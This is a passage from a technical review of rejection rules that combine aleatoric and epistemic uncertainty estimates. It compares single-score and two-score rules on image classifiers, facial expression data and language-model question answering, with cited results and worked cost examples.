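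Mukherjee, Kloft and colleagues also report accuracy on MAQA* questions grouped by high and low values of each estimate, which lets us compare rejection rules. They compare the separate heads with semantic entropy, which samples several answers and measures how much they differ in meaning. Accepting the half of the questions with the lower epistemic estimate raised accuracy from 67% to 78% with semantic entropy and from 71% to 80% with the separate heads. Semantic entropy gained slightly more, even though its two estimates were more correlated, at 0.85. With the separate heads, accepting only questions that were low on both estimates cut coverage to 24% and reduced accuracy to 76%. These figures need some caution because the paper elsewhere gives the model with separate heads an accuracy of 63.5%, but they repeat the pattern in the restaurant reviews.

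## Rejection rules built on two estimates, compared with one score

There are at least five ways to use an aleatoric estimate, a, and an epistemic estimate, e, to decide which inputs to reject. One is to reject an input whenever either estimate is high.

1. Total uncertainty: reject the input if a + e exceeds a threshold.
2. Reject-or-classify: reject if e exceeds a threshold, whatever the value of a.
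3. Either-or: set a threshold for each estimate and reject if at least one estimate exceeds its own.
4. Weighted sum: choose a weight w and reject if a + we exceeds a threshold.
5. Unified calibration: turn e into the probability of an extra class, "none of the training classes", and reject if that class is the most probable.

Suppose that an ensemble trained on cows and camels gives these estimates.

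| Photograph | a | e | a + e | a + 5e |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear cow | 0.05 | 0.01 | 0.06 | 0.10 |
| Slightly blurred cow | 0.35 | 0.01 | 0.36 | 0.40 |
| Badly blurred animal | 0.67 | 0.01 | 0.68 | 0.72 |
| Screwdriver | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

The user wants to accept both cows, since an aleatoric estimate of 0.35 corresponds to a probability of about 0.89 for the right label, and to reject the other two photographs. No threshold on the total can do this, because the screwdriver has a lower total than the slightly blurred cow. Reject-or-classify rejects the screwdriver but can't separate the badly blurred animal from the cows. An either-or rule with thresholds of 0.5 for a and 0.05 for e and a weighted sum with a weight of 5 and a threshold of 0.5 both make all four decisions correctly.

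These two rules differ on other inputs. The either-or rule accepts a photograph with a = 0.40 and e = 0.04 because both values are below their thresholds, but the weighted rule rejects it because its weighted sum is 0.60. The either-or rule rejects a photograph of a cow seen from overhead, with a = 0.02 and e = 0.06, because it is unusual, while the weighted rule accepts it because the label is clear.

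The simpler rules are special cases of the more complicated ones. A weighted sum with w = 1 is the total, and one with a very large w ranks inputs almost exactly as e does. An either-or rule with a threshold on a that no input reaches is reject-or-classify. So if we choose the weights and thresholds on the same data used to score the rules, a more flexible rule can't score worse than the simpler ones it includes. Any advantage it has on that data may disappear on new inputs.

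### What a second threshold costs

Here, a good input is one that is familiar and that the classifier labels correctly. An either-or rule rejects an input when either estimate exceeds its threshold, so adding a second threshold usually reduces coverage of good inputs. Suppose each threshold alone rejects 5% of good inputs. If the two estimates are independent on good inputs, a good input passes both thresholds with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, and the rule rejects 9.75% of good inputs. If the estimates rank all inputs identically, the rule still rejects only 5%, but the second threshold rejects no inputs that the first would accept.

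| Rank correlation on good inputs | Good inputs rejected |
|---|---|
| 0 | 9.75% |
| 0.78 | 7.6% |
| 0.93 | 6.5% |
| 1 | 5% |

The middle rows assume the two scores are jointly normal. They use the lowest correlation on ImageNet in the 2024 benchmark and a typical lower value on CIFAR-10.

A fair comparison allows the single score to reject as many good inputs as the combined rule does. Suppose a novelty score is normally distributed and averages two standard deviations higher on novel inputs than on good ones. A threshold that rejects 5% of good inputs catches 64% of novel ones. If an independent second estimate also rejects 5% of good inputs, the combined rule rejects 9.75% of them. Relaxing the original threshold until it rejects 9.75% would catch 76% of novel inputs, so adding a second estimate that raised the catch from 64% to only 70% would be worse.

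The correlation on failures matters separately. If each estimate catches 60% of the failures, the either-or rule catches 84% when the estimates are independent on failures and still 60% when they are identical. The ideal pair would agree on good inputs, so that the second threshold rejects no more of them, and disagree on failures, so that it catches more. A rank correlation over the whole pool mixes these two effects, and good inputs usually make up most of the pool. A high overall correlation could even be an advantage, provided the estimates differ on the few inputs that the rule should reject.

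### Why a weight can improve on the total

The true total T is the best score for a user who only wants fewer errors, so it may seem odd that a weighted sum could beat it. (A heavier weight on the true regret is optimal when the user also limits avoidable errors, but that is a different aim.) The explanation is that the rule has only estimates. A prediction for the screwdriver is always wrong, yet its estimated total is 0.30, because the members of the ensemble mostly agree on a wrong label. Its epistemic estimate is higher than the slightly blurred cow's, but not by enough to make up for the difference in a. The two weighted sums are equal when

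0.35 + 0.01w = 0.20 + 0.10w,

which gives w = 1.67. Any larger weight puts the screwdriver above the cow.

If a were exact and e were always one-fifth of the true epistemic uncertainty, a + 5e would recover the true total. In practice, the ratio between e and the true value varies, so a weight can only correct the average error. It can't help if every member gives the same wrong answer, because e is then zero. A large weight also magnifies noise. If two equally clear images of cows have epistemic estimates of 0.01 and 0.06 by chance, a weight of 5 increases the difference from 0.05 to 0.25.

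The weight is also hard to choose. The engineers can use familiar validation photographs to find the weight that best ranks familiar errors, but not to measure how far e falls short on inputs they have never seen. They can tune the weight on another collection of novel photographs, but the tuned weight will suit later inputs only if those inputs resemble the collection.

### Unified calibration on ImageNet

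Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz designed unified calibration to avoid training on novel examples. They treat the epistemic score as given and learn how to combine it with the classifier's logits.

1. Divide all the logits by one number, chosen on familiar validation photographs, so that the label probabilities better match the classifier's accuracy.
2. Compute the epistemic score of each validation photograph and find the value that 5% of them exceed.
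3. Relabel those 5% as "none of the training classes".
4. Learn a curve that converts the epistemic score into an extra logit, by minimising the log loss on the relabelled set.
5. For a new input, apply softmax to the ordinary logits and the extra one together, and reject the input if the extra class has the largest probability.

In the table, an overhead cow and a blurred animal have the same epistemic score, so they get the same extra logit.

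| Photograph | Logits for cow, camel | Extra logit | P(cow) | P(camel) | P(neither) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overhead cow | 4, 0 | 1 | 0.94 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Blurred animal | 0.4, 0 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.52 |
| Screwdriver | 3, 0 | 5 | 0.12 | 0.01 | 0.88 |

Reject-or-classify would have to treat the first two photographs alike, while unified calibration accepts the cow and rejects the blurred animal. Unified calibration also gives a probability for each decision, whereas reject-or-classify always sets the probability that the input is novel to 0 or 1.

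However, unified calibration rejects ambiguous inputs only if their logits are low. If the blurred animal had logits of 4 and 4, the probabilities would be 0.49, 0.49 and 0.02, and the rule would accept it. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz give the probabilities 0.4, 0.6 and 0 as an example of an input with aleatoric but no epistemic uncertainty, and the rule accepts that input too. To reject such inputs reliably, a user would need to add a threshold on the largest of the three probabilities, as in Chow's rule.

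We can see when the method beats reject-or-classify by looking at the inputs on which the two rules disagree. Let B be the inputs that only unified calibration rejects and C those that only reject-or-classify rejects. On novel inputs, unified calibration makes fewer errors if more of them fall in B than in C. On familiar inputs, it gains the correct predictions in C and loses those in B. (Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz write that many familiar inputs in C would favour reject-or-classify, but their own formula gives the opposite.)

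They tested both rules on a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet, with half of the ImageNet validation photographs for calibration and the other half for testing. The novel photographs came from five other collections. They tried four epistemic scores:

- the negative of the largest logit
- ASH, which sets most of the network's features to zero and the rest to a constant
- the Mahalanobis distance to the nearest class mean
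- the average distance to the nearest validation photographs in feature space

Mislabeling or rejecting a familiar photograph counts as an error, as does accepting a novel one. Each cell in the table shows the error rate in percent, first with reject-or-classify and then with unified calibration.

| Test photographs | Largest logit | ASH | Mahalanobis | Nearest neighbours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet (familiar) | 25.2 → 25.4 | 25.8 → 25.8 | 34.1 → 33.6 | 27.4 → 27.1 |
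| NINCO (novel, similar) | 77.2 → 75.0 | 67.6 → 66.2 | 30.8 → 30.4 | 73.3 → 68.2 |
| iNaturalist (novel) | 51.8 → 48.3 | 15.9 → 15.7 | 16.5 → 14.3 | 58.5 → 51.1 |
| OpenImage-O (novel) | 58.6 → 55.3 | 34.6 → 33.3 | 21.5 → 19.6 | 55.3 → 49.4 |

Unified calibration reduced the error on novel photographs in every cell, by up to 7.4 points. With nearest neighbours, it also reduced the error on familiar ones. Reducing both errors is good evidence that the logits and the distance score carry different information, because changing the threshold of reject-or-classify can't do this. A threshold that accepts more familiar inputs also accepts more novel ones.

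The results for the largest logit are less convincing, because the epistemic score and the competing quantity are both functions of that logit. If the learned curve rises with the epistemic score, unified calibration is equivalent to a different threshold on the largest logit. Unified calibration caught a few more novel photographs and made slightly more errors on familiar ones, as a stricter threshold would. A stricter threshold may also explain some of the gains in the other columns.

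The choice of score mattered far more than the choice of rule. On a pool split equally between familiar and NINCO photographs, nearest neighbours would give an average error of 50.4% with reject-or-classify and 47.7% with unified calibration. Switching reject-or-classify to the Mahalanobis distance would lower its average error to 32.5%. Part of that advantage comes from a threshold that rejected too many photographs. The Mahalanobis error on familiar photographs was 24.9% on the calibration half but 34.1% on the test half, so the rule probably rejected many more of them than the intended 5%.

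The experiment's design also limits what we can learn from it about ambiguity. A familiar photograph that the classifier would mislabel counts as an error whether the rule accepts or rejects it. Catching these misclassifications therefore doesn't reduce a rule's error count, even though it is the main reason to include an aleatoric estimate. The experiment does show that the logits help separate novel inputs from familiar ones.

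On artificially corrupted photographs of familiar classes, the error rose by 0.2 to 1.0 points with all four scores. When the network was a vision transformer instead, the improvements on novel photographs were mostly smaller with three of the four scores. With the Mahalanobis distance, the error rose slightly on three of the novel collections. With ASH, the improvements were larger on three of the five collections, but unified calibration still accepted more than 80% of the novel photographs in each. Chaudhuri and Lopez-Paz used one fixed split of the data, so there are no error bars.

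Replacing the curve in the fourth step with a straight line on the ResNet-50 lowered the error on iNaturalist from 58.5% to 34.9% with nearest neighbours, but raised it from 15.9% to 50.3% with ASH. Both changes are much larger than those in the table. Putting the two kinds of uncertainty on a common scale is therefore a substantial part of the problem, and familiar photographs alone may not be enough to solve it.

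They suggest a change that would bring the method closer to rejecting both kinds of failure. Engineers could relabel the validation photographs that the classifier confidently gets wrong, as well as the 5% that are most unusual. The extra class would then mean "do not trust this prediction" instead of "novel".

### Different measures for errors and for novelty

Another approach is to use the best measure for each kind of failure. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* compares how well measures based on the log, Brier and 0/1 losses reject errors and detect novel inputs.

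It tests error rejection with a random forest (an ensemble of decision trees) that predicts forest type from map data. The table shows the 0/1 loss on accepted inputs, averaged over all rejection levels, so lower is better.

| Loss behind the measure | Total | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log | 0.234 | 0.243 | 0.276 |
| Brier | 0.217 | 0.230 | 0.266 |
| 0/1 | 0.204 | 0.225 | 0.233 |

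Total uncertainty was better than either its aleatoric or epistemic part in every row, and the total based on the 0/1 loss was best overall, as the theory predicts. That total is one minus the largest average label probability, so rejecting inputs by it is Chow's rule applied to an ensemble. Replacing the entropy with this score reduced the average loss by 13% without separating the two uncertainties.

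Matching the losses mattered less for the other two tasks. When the task used the Brier loss, the totals based on the Brier and 0/1 losses scored 0.358 and 0.356, a smaller difference than the variation between runs. When the task used the log loss, the totals based on the log and Brier losses were almost equal, at 0.916 and 0.915.

To test novelty detection, the paper used ResNet-18 networks trained on CIFAR-10 and measured how well each version of the epistemic estimate separated CIFAR-10 images from images in other datasets. These are the AUROCs for a deep ensemble of five networks.

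| Novel photographs | Log loss | Brier loss | 0/1 loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | 0.860 | 0.852 | 0.762 |
| Places365 | 0.856 | 0.846 | 0.758 |
| House numbers | 0.872 | 0.868 | 0.776 |

The version based on the log loss, which is mutual information, did best. The 0/1 version did much worse because it is zero whenever all the members prefer the same label. For example, if one network gives the screwdriver a 0.99 probability of being a cow and another gives it 0.55, mutual information is positive but the 0/1 version is zero. The order was the same with dropout and the Laplace approximation, although the differences were smaller with the Laplace approximation.

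These two results suggest a rule that rejects an input if either the 0/1 total or the mutual information exceeds its threshold, using the total to catch errors and mutual information to catch novel inputs. The paper doesn't test such a rule. It also compares only epistemic measures on the novelty task, so it doesn't show that mutual information detects novel inputs better than the total does. In the comparison by Mukhoti and colleagues, an ensemble's total was slightly better than its mutual information on two of three collections of novel inputs. If the total detects novel inputs about as well as mutual information does, the second threshold would add little.

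### How much the best weighted sum gains

Paplhám and colleagues measured directly how much a second estimate can add. For every combination of limits on selective risk and selective regret, the true A and E determine the highest coverage that any rule can reach. The best rules form a surface of coverage, risk and regret, where no rule can improve one quantity without worsening another.

The Pareto gap is the average distance from this surface to the nearest results that a method's own estimates can achieve. It counts only the quantities on which the method does worse, and measures risk and regret relative to their values when the method accepts every input. A gap of 0 means the method reaches the surface, and a gap of 1 corresponds to rejecting at random.

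For each method, they computed the gap with four scores: a alone, e alone, a + e, and the best weighted sum. To find the best weighted sum, they divided each estimate by its standard deviation and tried weights in 361 directions, including negative ones. They chose the weights on the test set, so the weighted sum could never do worse than the best of the other three scores, and its advantage is an upper limit on what a user could expect.

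A second score can help only where true risk and regret rank the inputs differently. They did on Pig and on Treeversity#6, the collection of tree photographs, where their correlation was about 0.5 for networks trained on the full distribution of people's labels. Two good estimates would have been valuable on these datasets, but the typical gain was small. The best weighted sum had a gap of 0.40 on Pig, 4% smaller than that of the best single estimate, and 0.28 on Treeversity#6, 9% smaller.

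Some methods gained more, such as BatchEnsemble, a kind of ensemble that needs less compute. It cut its gap on Treeversity#6 by 22%, to 0.19, the smallest gap of any method on that dataset. The typical gain was largest on QualityMRI, at 38%, but this result is unreliable because the methods' rankings on the regret task were unrelated between two runs on that dataset.

The detailed figures for CIFAR-10H show that low correlation between the estimates did not lead to a small gap.

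| Method | Correlation of a and e | Gap, a | Gap, e | Gap, a + e | Gap, best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evidential network | 0.999 | 0.066 | 0.066 | 0.066 | 0.064 |
| Deep ensemble | 0.77 | 0.269 | 0.272 | 0.269 | 0.262 |
| Deep Deterministic Uncertainty | 0.64 | 0.333 | 0.318 | 0.318 | 0.264 |
| Natural posterior network | −0.63 | 0.372 | 0.959 | 0.348 | 0.280 |

The evidential network had by far the smallest gap, even though its two estimates were practically the same number. The gap is relative to each classifier's own losses, so this means that the network's single ranking came close to the best possible one for its own predictions, not that it made the fewest errors. The natural posterior network, a later version of the posterior network, had much less correlated estimates and the largest gap of the four.

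A weight seems most useful when the two estimates vary on very different scales, as in Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, which measures novelty from the density of features. Simply adding its two estimates gained nothing over the density score alone, probably because that score varies much more than the entropy and so determines almost the whole sum. The weighted sum cut the method's gap by 17%, one of the largest improvements on this dataset. But even with the best weight, the method only matched the deep ensemble, whose unweighted total did almost as well.

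The same experiments are evidence against the assumption that e is the better guide to avoidable errors. Paplhám and colleagues ranked the photographs by each estimate and measured the average regret on the accepted ones. For 13 of the 14 methods, all but Deep Deterministic Uncertainty, the aleatoric estimate did better than the epistemic one, although often only slightly. The natural posterior network's epistemic estimate did worse than a random order.

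### Good novelty detectors are not the best at finding avoidable errors

A rule that uses a separate epistemic estimate needs a way to choose the estimation method. Paplhám and colleagues ranked the 14 methods twice, by how well their epistemic estimates identified regret and by how well they detected novel inputs. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation between the two rankings was 0.18 when the novel photographs resembled the familiar ones and 0.04 when they were very different.

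Random variation is unlikely to explain why the two tests rank the methods differently. Two runs of the regret task with different random starting points gave almost identical rankings, with a correlation of 0.93. Rankings for detecting novel photographs were also consistent, with a correlation of 0.92 between photographs similar to the training data and very different ones. The tests are each stable but measure different things, as the theory of the best scores predicts.

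How much the regret and novelty rankings disagree depends on the dataset and the loss. Their median correlation was 0.21 across the datasets where the regret ranking was stable enough to use. The correlations were higher, at 0.64 and 0.47, on an age-estimation dataset of faces. On CIFAR-10H, the correlation rose to between 0.22 and 0.53 when regret came from the Brier or 0/1 loss instead of the log loss.

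By contrast, the ranking by regret was very similar to the ranking by ordinary error rejection on CIFAR-10H, with a correlation of 0.96, but the correlation fell to 0.25 on Treeversity#6 for networks trained on the full distribution of people's labels. Someone choosing a method for a rejection rule can therefore often use a standard error-rejection benchmark to find one that also limits avoidable errors. A high novelty-detection score is much weaker evidence that a method will limit those errors.

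### Testing one score against two on a mixed pool

None of these experiments directly tests whether separating the two kinds of uncertainty gives a better rejection rule. Unified calibration was scored on familiar and novel photographs separately, with no credit for rejecting misclassifications, and the Pareto gap involves no novel inputs. A direct test needs familiar and novel inputs in one pool, and such tests are rare. In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) call this joint evaluation under-explored. They cite four earlier papers that argue for it, but all four assume that a single score is enough. They also mention SIRC, a method by Xia and Bouganis that combines several scores but was evaluated on familiar and novel data separately.

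Their own experiments compare a one-score rule with a two-score rule on a mixed pool of familiar and novel inputs. In the two-score rule, one score measures novelty and the other measures confidence in the label, often as the largest label probability. The rule accepts an input only if both scores pass their thresholds. Accepting an input counts as an error if the input is novel, or if it is familiar but misclassified.

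F1 summarises the results by combining precision and recall. Precision is the share of accepted inputs that are familiar and correctly labelled. Recall is the share of all familiar inputs that the rule accepts and the classifier labels correctly. F1 is twice their product divided by their sum. Suppose a pool has 100 familiar and 100 novel photographs, and a single-score rule accepts 70 correctly classified, 10 misclassified and 10 novel ones. Precision is 70/90, recall is 70/100 and F1 is 0.74. If a novelty threshold then removes eight of the novel photographs and two of the correctly classified ones, precision rises to 68/80, recall falls to 68/100 and F1 rises to 0.76.

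A joint measure can settle cases where separate tests conflict. Li, Sha and colleagues trained two networks on CIFAR-100, one normally and one with CutMix, which pastes parts of training images into one another. The CutMix network was slightly more accurate and better at detecting handwritten digits as novel, but worse at ranking its own errors. The normally trained network was better overall on the mixed pool.

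Across the OpenOOD benchmark, a standard collection of novelty tests, they report that classifiers were substantially more reliable with two scores than with one. The gains were notable when the novel inputs were very different from the training data but only marginal when they were similar. This is the most direct support for using two scores, but the two were a confidence score and a novelty score, which need not be the aleatoric and epistemic parts of one decomposition.

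The comparison also favours two scores by construction. The reported F1 is the highest that any pair of thresholds achieves on the evaluation set. Two scores can never do worse than one, because setting the novelty threshold low enough to pass every input leaves the single-score rule. A second measure, based on the risk-coverage curve, similarly takes the lowest risk that any pair achieves at each level of coverage. With thousands of photographs, a useless second score would gain little from choosing thresholds this way, so a substantial improvement probably reflects real information about these novel inputs.

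But an engineer has to set both thresholds before seeing the novel inputs. If those inputs pass the novelty threshold, as photographs similar to the training data often do, the second score rejects few of them and still rejects some good predictions. The small gains on similar inputs could then become losses. Choosing the thresholds on one collection of novel photographs and testing them on another would show how often this happens.

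## When the reason for rejecting changes what should happen next

The tests so far treat all rejections alike, but a system may be able to respond to a rejected input in several ways. De Jong and colleagues give the example of two photographs. One clearly shows a kind of object the classifier has not learned. In the other, something hides the object. An expert can probably name the unfamiliar object, so the system should ask one. For the second photograph, somebody has to take a new picture, because the expert can't see the hidden object either.

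This argument for separating the two kinds of uncertainty holds even if using two estimates to choose which inputs to reject works no better than using one score, because the estimates only have to sort the rejected inputs by cause. Ideally, the unfamiliar object would raise only the epistemic estimate and the hidden object only the aleatoric one. De Jong and colleagues report that in practice the epistemic estimate is high for both, a failure of orthogonality, and only the aleatoric estimate differs between them. A system that sends every input with a high epistemic estimate to an expert would therefore send both photographs, so it would do better to check the aleatoric estimate first.

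### Two photographs with the same total uncertainty

The costs and error rates in this example are invented. A system labels photographs as cows or camels, and each wrong label costs 100. An expert charges 10 to label the same photograph and does it as well as anyone could. Taking a new, sharp photograph for the classifier to label costs 15.

One of the two rejected photographs clearly shows a rare breed of cow that the classifier has not learned, with Bayes risk A = 0.02 and regret E = 0.38. The other is a blurred photograph of an ordinary animal, with A = 0.38 and E = 0.02. The true total is 0.40 for both, so a rule that uses only the total must treat them alike. Sending a photograph to the expert removes the regret but not the Bayes risk. We assume that taking a new photograph removes the Bayes risk but not the regret, since the classifier still would not know the breed.

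| Action | Cost for the rare breed | Cost for the blurred animal |
|---|---|---|
| Accept the prediction | 40 | 40 |
| Ask the expert | 10 + 2 = 12 | 10 + 38 = 48 |
| Take a new photograph | 15 + 38 = 53 | 15 + 2 = 17 |

For the rare breed, taking a new photograph costs 41 more than asking the expert. For the blurred animal, asking the expert costs 31 more than taking a new photograph. Either mistake is worse than accepting the original prediction.

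The best action depends on both A and E. Asking the expert is better than accepting when E is above 0.10, by the earlier rule of paying a fee only when the regret exceeds it. Taking a new photograph is better than accepting when A is above 0.15. If both conditions hold, asking the expert is better than taking a new photograph when A is less than E + 0.05.

### How often the system must identify the right cause

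Suppose that half the rejected photographs are like the rare breed and half are like the blurred animal. Asking the expert about all of them costs 30 on average, and taking new photographs of all of them costs 35. Choosing the right action every time would cost only 14.5. If the estimates identify the cause correctly with probability q for both kinds, the average cost is

14.5q + 50.5(1 − q) = 50.5 − 36q,

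which is below 30 when q is above 57%.

Routing is better than taking the best single action for all rejected inputs if the total saving on the inputs it moves to a better action exceeds the total loss on those it moves to a worse one. This condition is harder to meet when one cause of rejection is much more common. If 90% of the rejected photographs are blurred, retaking all of them costs 20.6 on average, and routing has to be right 87% of the time to do better.

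A system can also use one score twice, by taking a new photograph after every rejection and asking the expert only if the total uncertainty is still high. The blurred animal would then cost 17 and the rare breed 25, an average of 21 if the two are equally common. Routing that makes only one choice per photograph would need to be right 82% of the time to beat this. If it could also ask the expert after an unhelpful new photograph, it would need to be right only 70% of the time. The case for separate estimates is therefore strongest when trying one action before another is slow, expensive or impossible.

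### Ambiguous faces and corrupted images

*Interpretable Uncertainty Routing Separating Emotion Ambiguity from Distribution Shift* (Inoshita and Ueno, 2026) describes a facial expression recognition system that responds differently to each kind of uncertainty. If the epistemic estimate exceeds a threshold, the system rejects the image and leaves it to a person. Otherwise, if the aleatoric estimate is high, it reports that the expression is ambiguous. It labels the remaining images as usual.

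The researchers trained an ensemble of five networks on FERPlus, a set of face images each labelled by ten people, who chose from eight emotion categories. The ensemble was about 86% accurate. Before using the two uncertainty estimates, the researchers compared them with evidence from outside the model. The aleatoric estimate should be higher for images on which the ten people disagreed more, and the epistemic estimate should be higher for images the researchers had corrupted with noise, blur or other damage.

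| Check | Aleatoric estimate | Epistemic estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Rank correlation with human disagreement | 0.657 | 0.586 |
| AUROC for the faces with most disagreement | 0.897 | 0.861 |
| Average AUROC for corrupted images | 0.587 | 0.599 |

Each estimate was better at its own task, but the margins were small, and on corrupted images the difference was only 0.012. Under the heaviest corruption, the epistemic estimate had an average AUROC of 0.699 over five kinds of damage, against 0.663 for a single network's confidence. But it did worse than the single network's confidence when a block covered the centre of the face. That case is much like the hidden object, and a human reviewer may not be able to read the covered face either.

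Inoshita and Ueno tested the routing on equal numbers of clean and corrupted images. With the threshold set to reject 70% of the corrupted images, rejecting by the epistemic estimate kept 18.0% of the ambiguous clean faces, while rejecting by a single network's largest label probability kept 9.8%. They describe this as a roughly 1.8-fold improvement, but rejecting images at random at the same rate would have kept 30%. The system rejected 82% of the faces it was supposed to report as ambiguous, compared with 70% of the corrupted images.

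The paper's summary measure, which is equivalent to an AUROC for ranking corrupted images above ambiguous clean faces, gives the same result. Over 30 runs, the epistemic estimate averaged 0.492, the ensemble's total entropy 0.453 and the single network's largest probability 0.396. More than half of the epistemic estimate's gain over the single network therefore came from using an ensemble. A small classifier trained on seven features of the ensemble's output reached 0.476 on kinds of corruption it had not seen, compared with 0.431 for the epistemic estimate in the same test. None of these scores reliably separated the two groups.

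A single score could assign all three actions with two thresholds if it ranked clear faces lowest, ambiguous faces in the middle and novel inputs highest. The paper argues that no single score can reject novel inputs and keep ambiguous ones, because both have high predictive entropy. That rules out entropy, but not every score. The retention test itself used a single score, the epistemic estimate.

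The epistemic estimate barely distinguished the FERPlus faces from those in RAF-DB, a separate collection, with an AUROC of 0.538. Inoshita and Ueno consider this desirable because the change was mild by their distance measure. But accuracy fell to about 71% on RAF-DB, roughly doubling the error rate. Some of that fall may come from matching two different sets of emotion labels, but a rejection rule would still need to catch the extra errors. The estimate did better on 176 images that were not faces, with an AUROC of 0.754.

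For a user who only wants fewer errors, the paper recommends the simpler score, which is the single network's largest probability. Its area under the risk-coverage curve was 0.073, compared with 0.086 for the epistemic estimate (lower is better).

### Clarifying questions and missing knowledge

The right next step for a language model also depends on the source of uncertainty. If a question has several possible meanings, the model should respond with a clarifying question. If the question is clear but the model lacks the information to answer it, the model should respond that it doesn't know or search for the answer.

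*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (Hou, Liu and colleagues, 2023) proposes a three-step method for separating the two cases without training several models.

1. Ask a language model to write several clarifications of the question. For "Who is the president of this country?", one might specify the United States and another France.
2. Have the model answer each clarified question several times, and group answers that have the same meaning.
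3. Apply the entropy decomposition to the answers, with clarifications in place of networks. The average entropy of the answers to each clarified question is the epistemic estimate, and the remainder is the aleatoric estimate.

Disagreement between clarifications is a sign of ambiguity rather than missing knowledge, so the disagreement term here measures aleatoric uncertainty and the other term measures epistemic uncertainty. If the model is certain of a different president for each of the two countries, the total is 0.693 and all of it is aleatoric. If a question has only one meaning but the model is equally split between two answers, the total is again 0.693, but all of it is epistemic. The best response differs between these two cases, as it did for the two photographs.

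Hou and colleagues tested the aleatoric estimate on 200 questions from AmbigQA, a collection of clear and ambiguous questions. Its AUROC for detecting the ambiguous ones was 0.717, compared with 0.549 for semantic entropy, which measures total uncertainty. When they replaced the generated clarifications with the dataset's own, their method's AUROC rose to 0.898, so its main weakness was in finding the possible meanings. They suggest showing the clarifications to the user as a list of options. In a simulation, the model's answers included the intended one more often as the number of clarifications rose.

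In *From Answers to Interpretations*, Nahum, Nayman and colleagues (2026) object that the model's ignorance can distort this measure of ambiguity. A model that knows little about either meaning of a question may give the same guess for both, which hides the ambiguity. It may also answer two wordings of the same meaning differently, which looks like ambiguity. To test this, they kept the clarifications fixed and changed only the model that answered them. On AmbigQA, smaller models lowered the AUROC by up to 0.042, although the questions were no less ambiguous. With newer models and three datasets, the method's AUROC ranged from 0.56 to 0.72.

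The proposed method leaves out the answers. It generates clarifications, merges those with the same meaning, estimates how likely each meaning is and computes the entropy of those probabilities. Its average detection AUROC was 0.633, slightly above the 0.609 of the best method that used answers, and it generated between 4 and 26 times less text. But because it ignores the answers, it can call for an unnecessary clarifying question when every meaning leads to the same answer.

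### Uncertainty that no clarification removes

Some uncertainty remains even after the user has fully clarified the question. If someone asks who will win a race, learning which race they mean does not tell us the winner. The method of Hou and colleagues would count the remaining uncertainty as epistemic, although a perfect model would have it too. They acknowledge that their epistemic estimate assumes that ambiguity in the question is the only source of aleatoric uncertainty.

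In *Specification-Aware Predictive Uncertainty Decomposition*, Vashurin, Seleznyov and colleagues (2026) therefore divide the total into three parts. Specification uncertainty is the expected reduction in Bayes risk from learning what the user means. Residual aleatoric uncertainty is the Bayes risk that remains after that. Epistemic uncertainty is still the regret. They match these parts, in order, with asking for clarification, declining to answer, and improving the model.

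The same division affects the choice between asking an expert and taking a new photograph. The example assumed that a sharp photograph would remove all of the blurred animal's Bayes risk. If no photograph could settle the label, A would still be 0.38 and E would still be 0.02, but the expected cost of taking a new photograph would be 15 + 40 = 55. Accepting the prediction would then have the lowest expected cost of the three actions, at 40. Even exact values of A and E are not always enough to choose the action, because A does not measure how much a better input would help.

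Vashurin and colleagues estimated all three parts using several models and several clarifications. On AmbigQA, the specification estimate detected ambiguous questions with an AUROC of 0.60 to 0.67, depending on the models. The aleatoric estimate from the ordinary entropy decomposition scored 0.49 to 0.51, no better than chance. The difference was much smaller on deliberately damaged questions, where the specification estimate scored 0.77 to 0.79 and the aleatoric estimate scored 0.74 to 0.77.

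### Questions with several correct answers

In *The Illusion of Certainty*, Tomov, Fuchsgruber and colleagues (2025) studied clear questions with more than one correct answer, such as "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" Heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct. They built the MAQA* and AmbigQA* datasets, took the true answer probabilities from counts in Wikipedia, and defined the model's true epistemic uncertainty as its regret under the log loss.

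Uncertainty scores work when only one answer is correct. In that case, if a model gives two answers a probability of 0.5 each, the correct one has only 0.5, so the epistemic uncertainty must be 0.693. But if both answers are correct and equally common, the same prediction is perfect and the epistemic uncertainty is zero. No score calculated from the prediction alone can distinguish these cases. Disagreement in an ensemble has the same problem, because members that are each certain of a different answer may still average to the true probabilities.

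The table shows how often several scores correctly rank a pair of questions by epistemic uncertainty. The ranges cover six language models, and 0.5 is chance. Every question in TriviaQA has a single correct answer.

| Score | TriviaQA | MAQA* | AmbigQA* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.73–0.91 | 0.52–0.59 | 0.57–0.67 |
| Mutual information between three models | 0.85–0.87 | 0.50–0.51 | 0.58–0.60 |
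| Small network trained on the model's internal activity | 0.69–0.80 | 0.56–0.64 | 0.61–0.62 |

The fall is large, but it does not directly measure how well the scores reject wrong answers. Suppose a model answers the fire question with "oxygen" 98% of the time and gives the other two answers 1% each. All three answers are correct, but the model's epistemic uncertainty by this definition is about 2.2 because it does not match the Wikipedia frequencies. Tomov and colleagues acknowledge that nobody has shown that language models would approach these frequencies with unlimited data. They also chose questions whose ambiguity a clarification cannot resolve, so their results do not test Hou and colleagues' method.

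In a follow-up, *Why Don't You Know?*, Goloburda, Vashurin and colleagues (2026) measured rejection more directly. They wrote 539 sets of three related questions: one with a single correct answer, one with several, and one that lacks information needed to answer it. Any valid answer to the first two counts as correct, but the model must ask for clarification on the third. They tested sixteen scores on five models and rescaled the results so that 1 is an ideal order of rejection and 0 is a random one.

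| Score | One correct answer | Several correct answers | One correct answer, plus unclear questions | All three kinds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.589 | 0.429 | 0.444 | 0.425 |
| Probability of the whole answer | 0.580 | 0.417 | 0.438 | 0.415 |
| Confidence the model states in words | 0.611 | 0.262 | 0.422 | 0.319 |

All sixteen scores did worse when missing knowledge was not the only source of uncertainty, but they remained much better than chance. This supports the concern of Tomov and colleagues, but it also shows that rejection can work much better than chance even when estimates of epistemic uncertainty are near random. The right response also depends on the source of uncertainty. A model that knows several correct answers can give one of them, so this kind of ambiguity is no reason to reject. However, the experiment tested only single scores, so it does not establish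 that a system with separate estimates would choose the right response more often.

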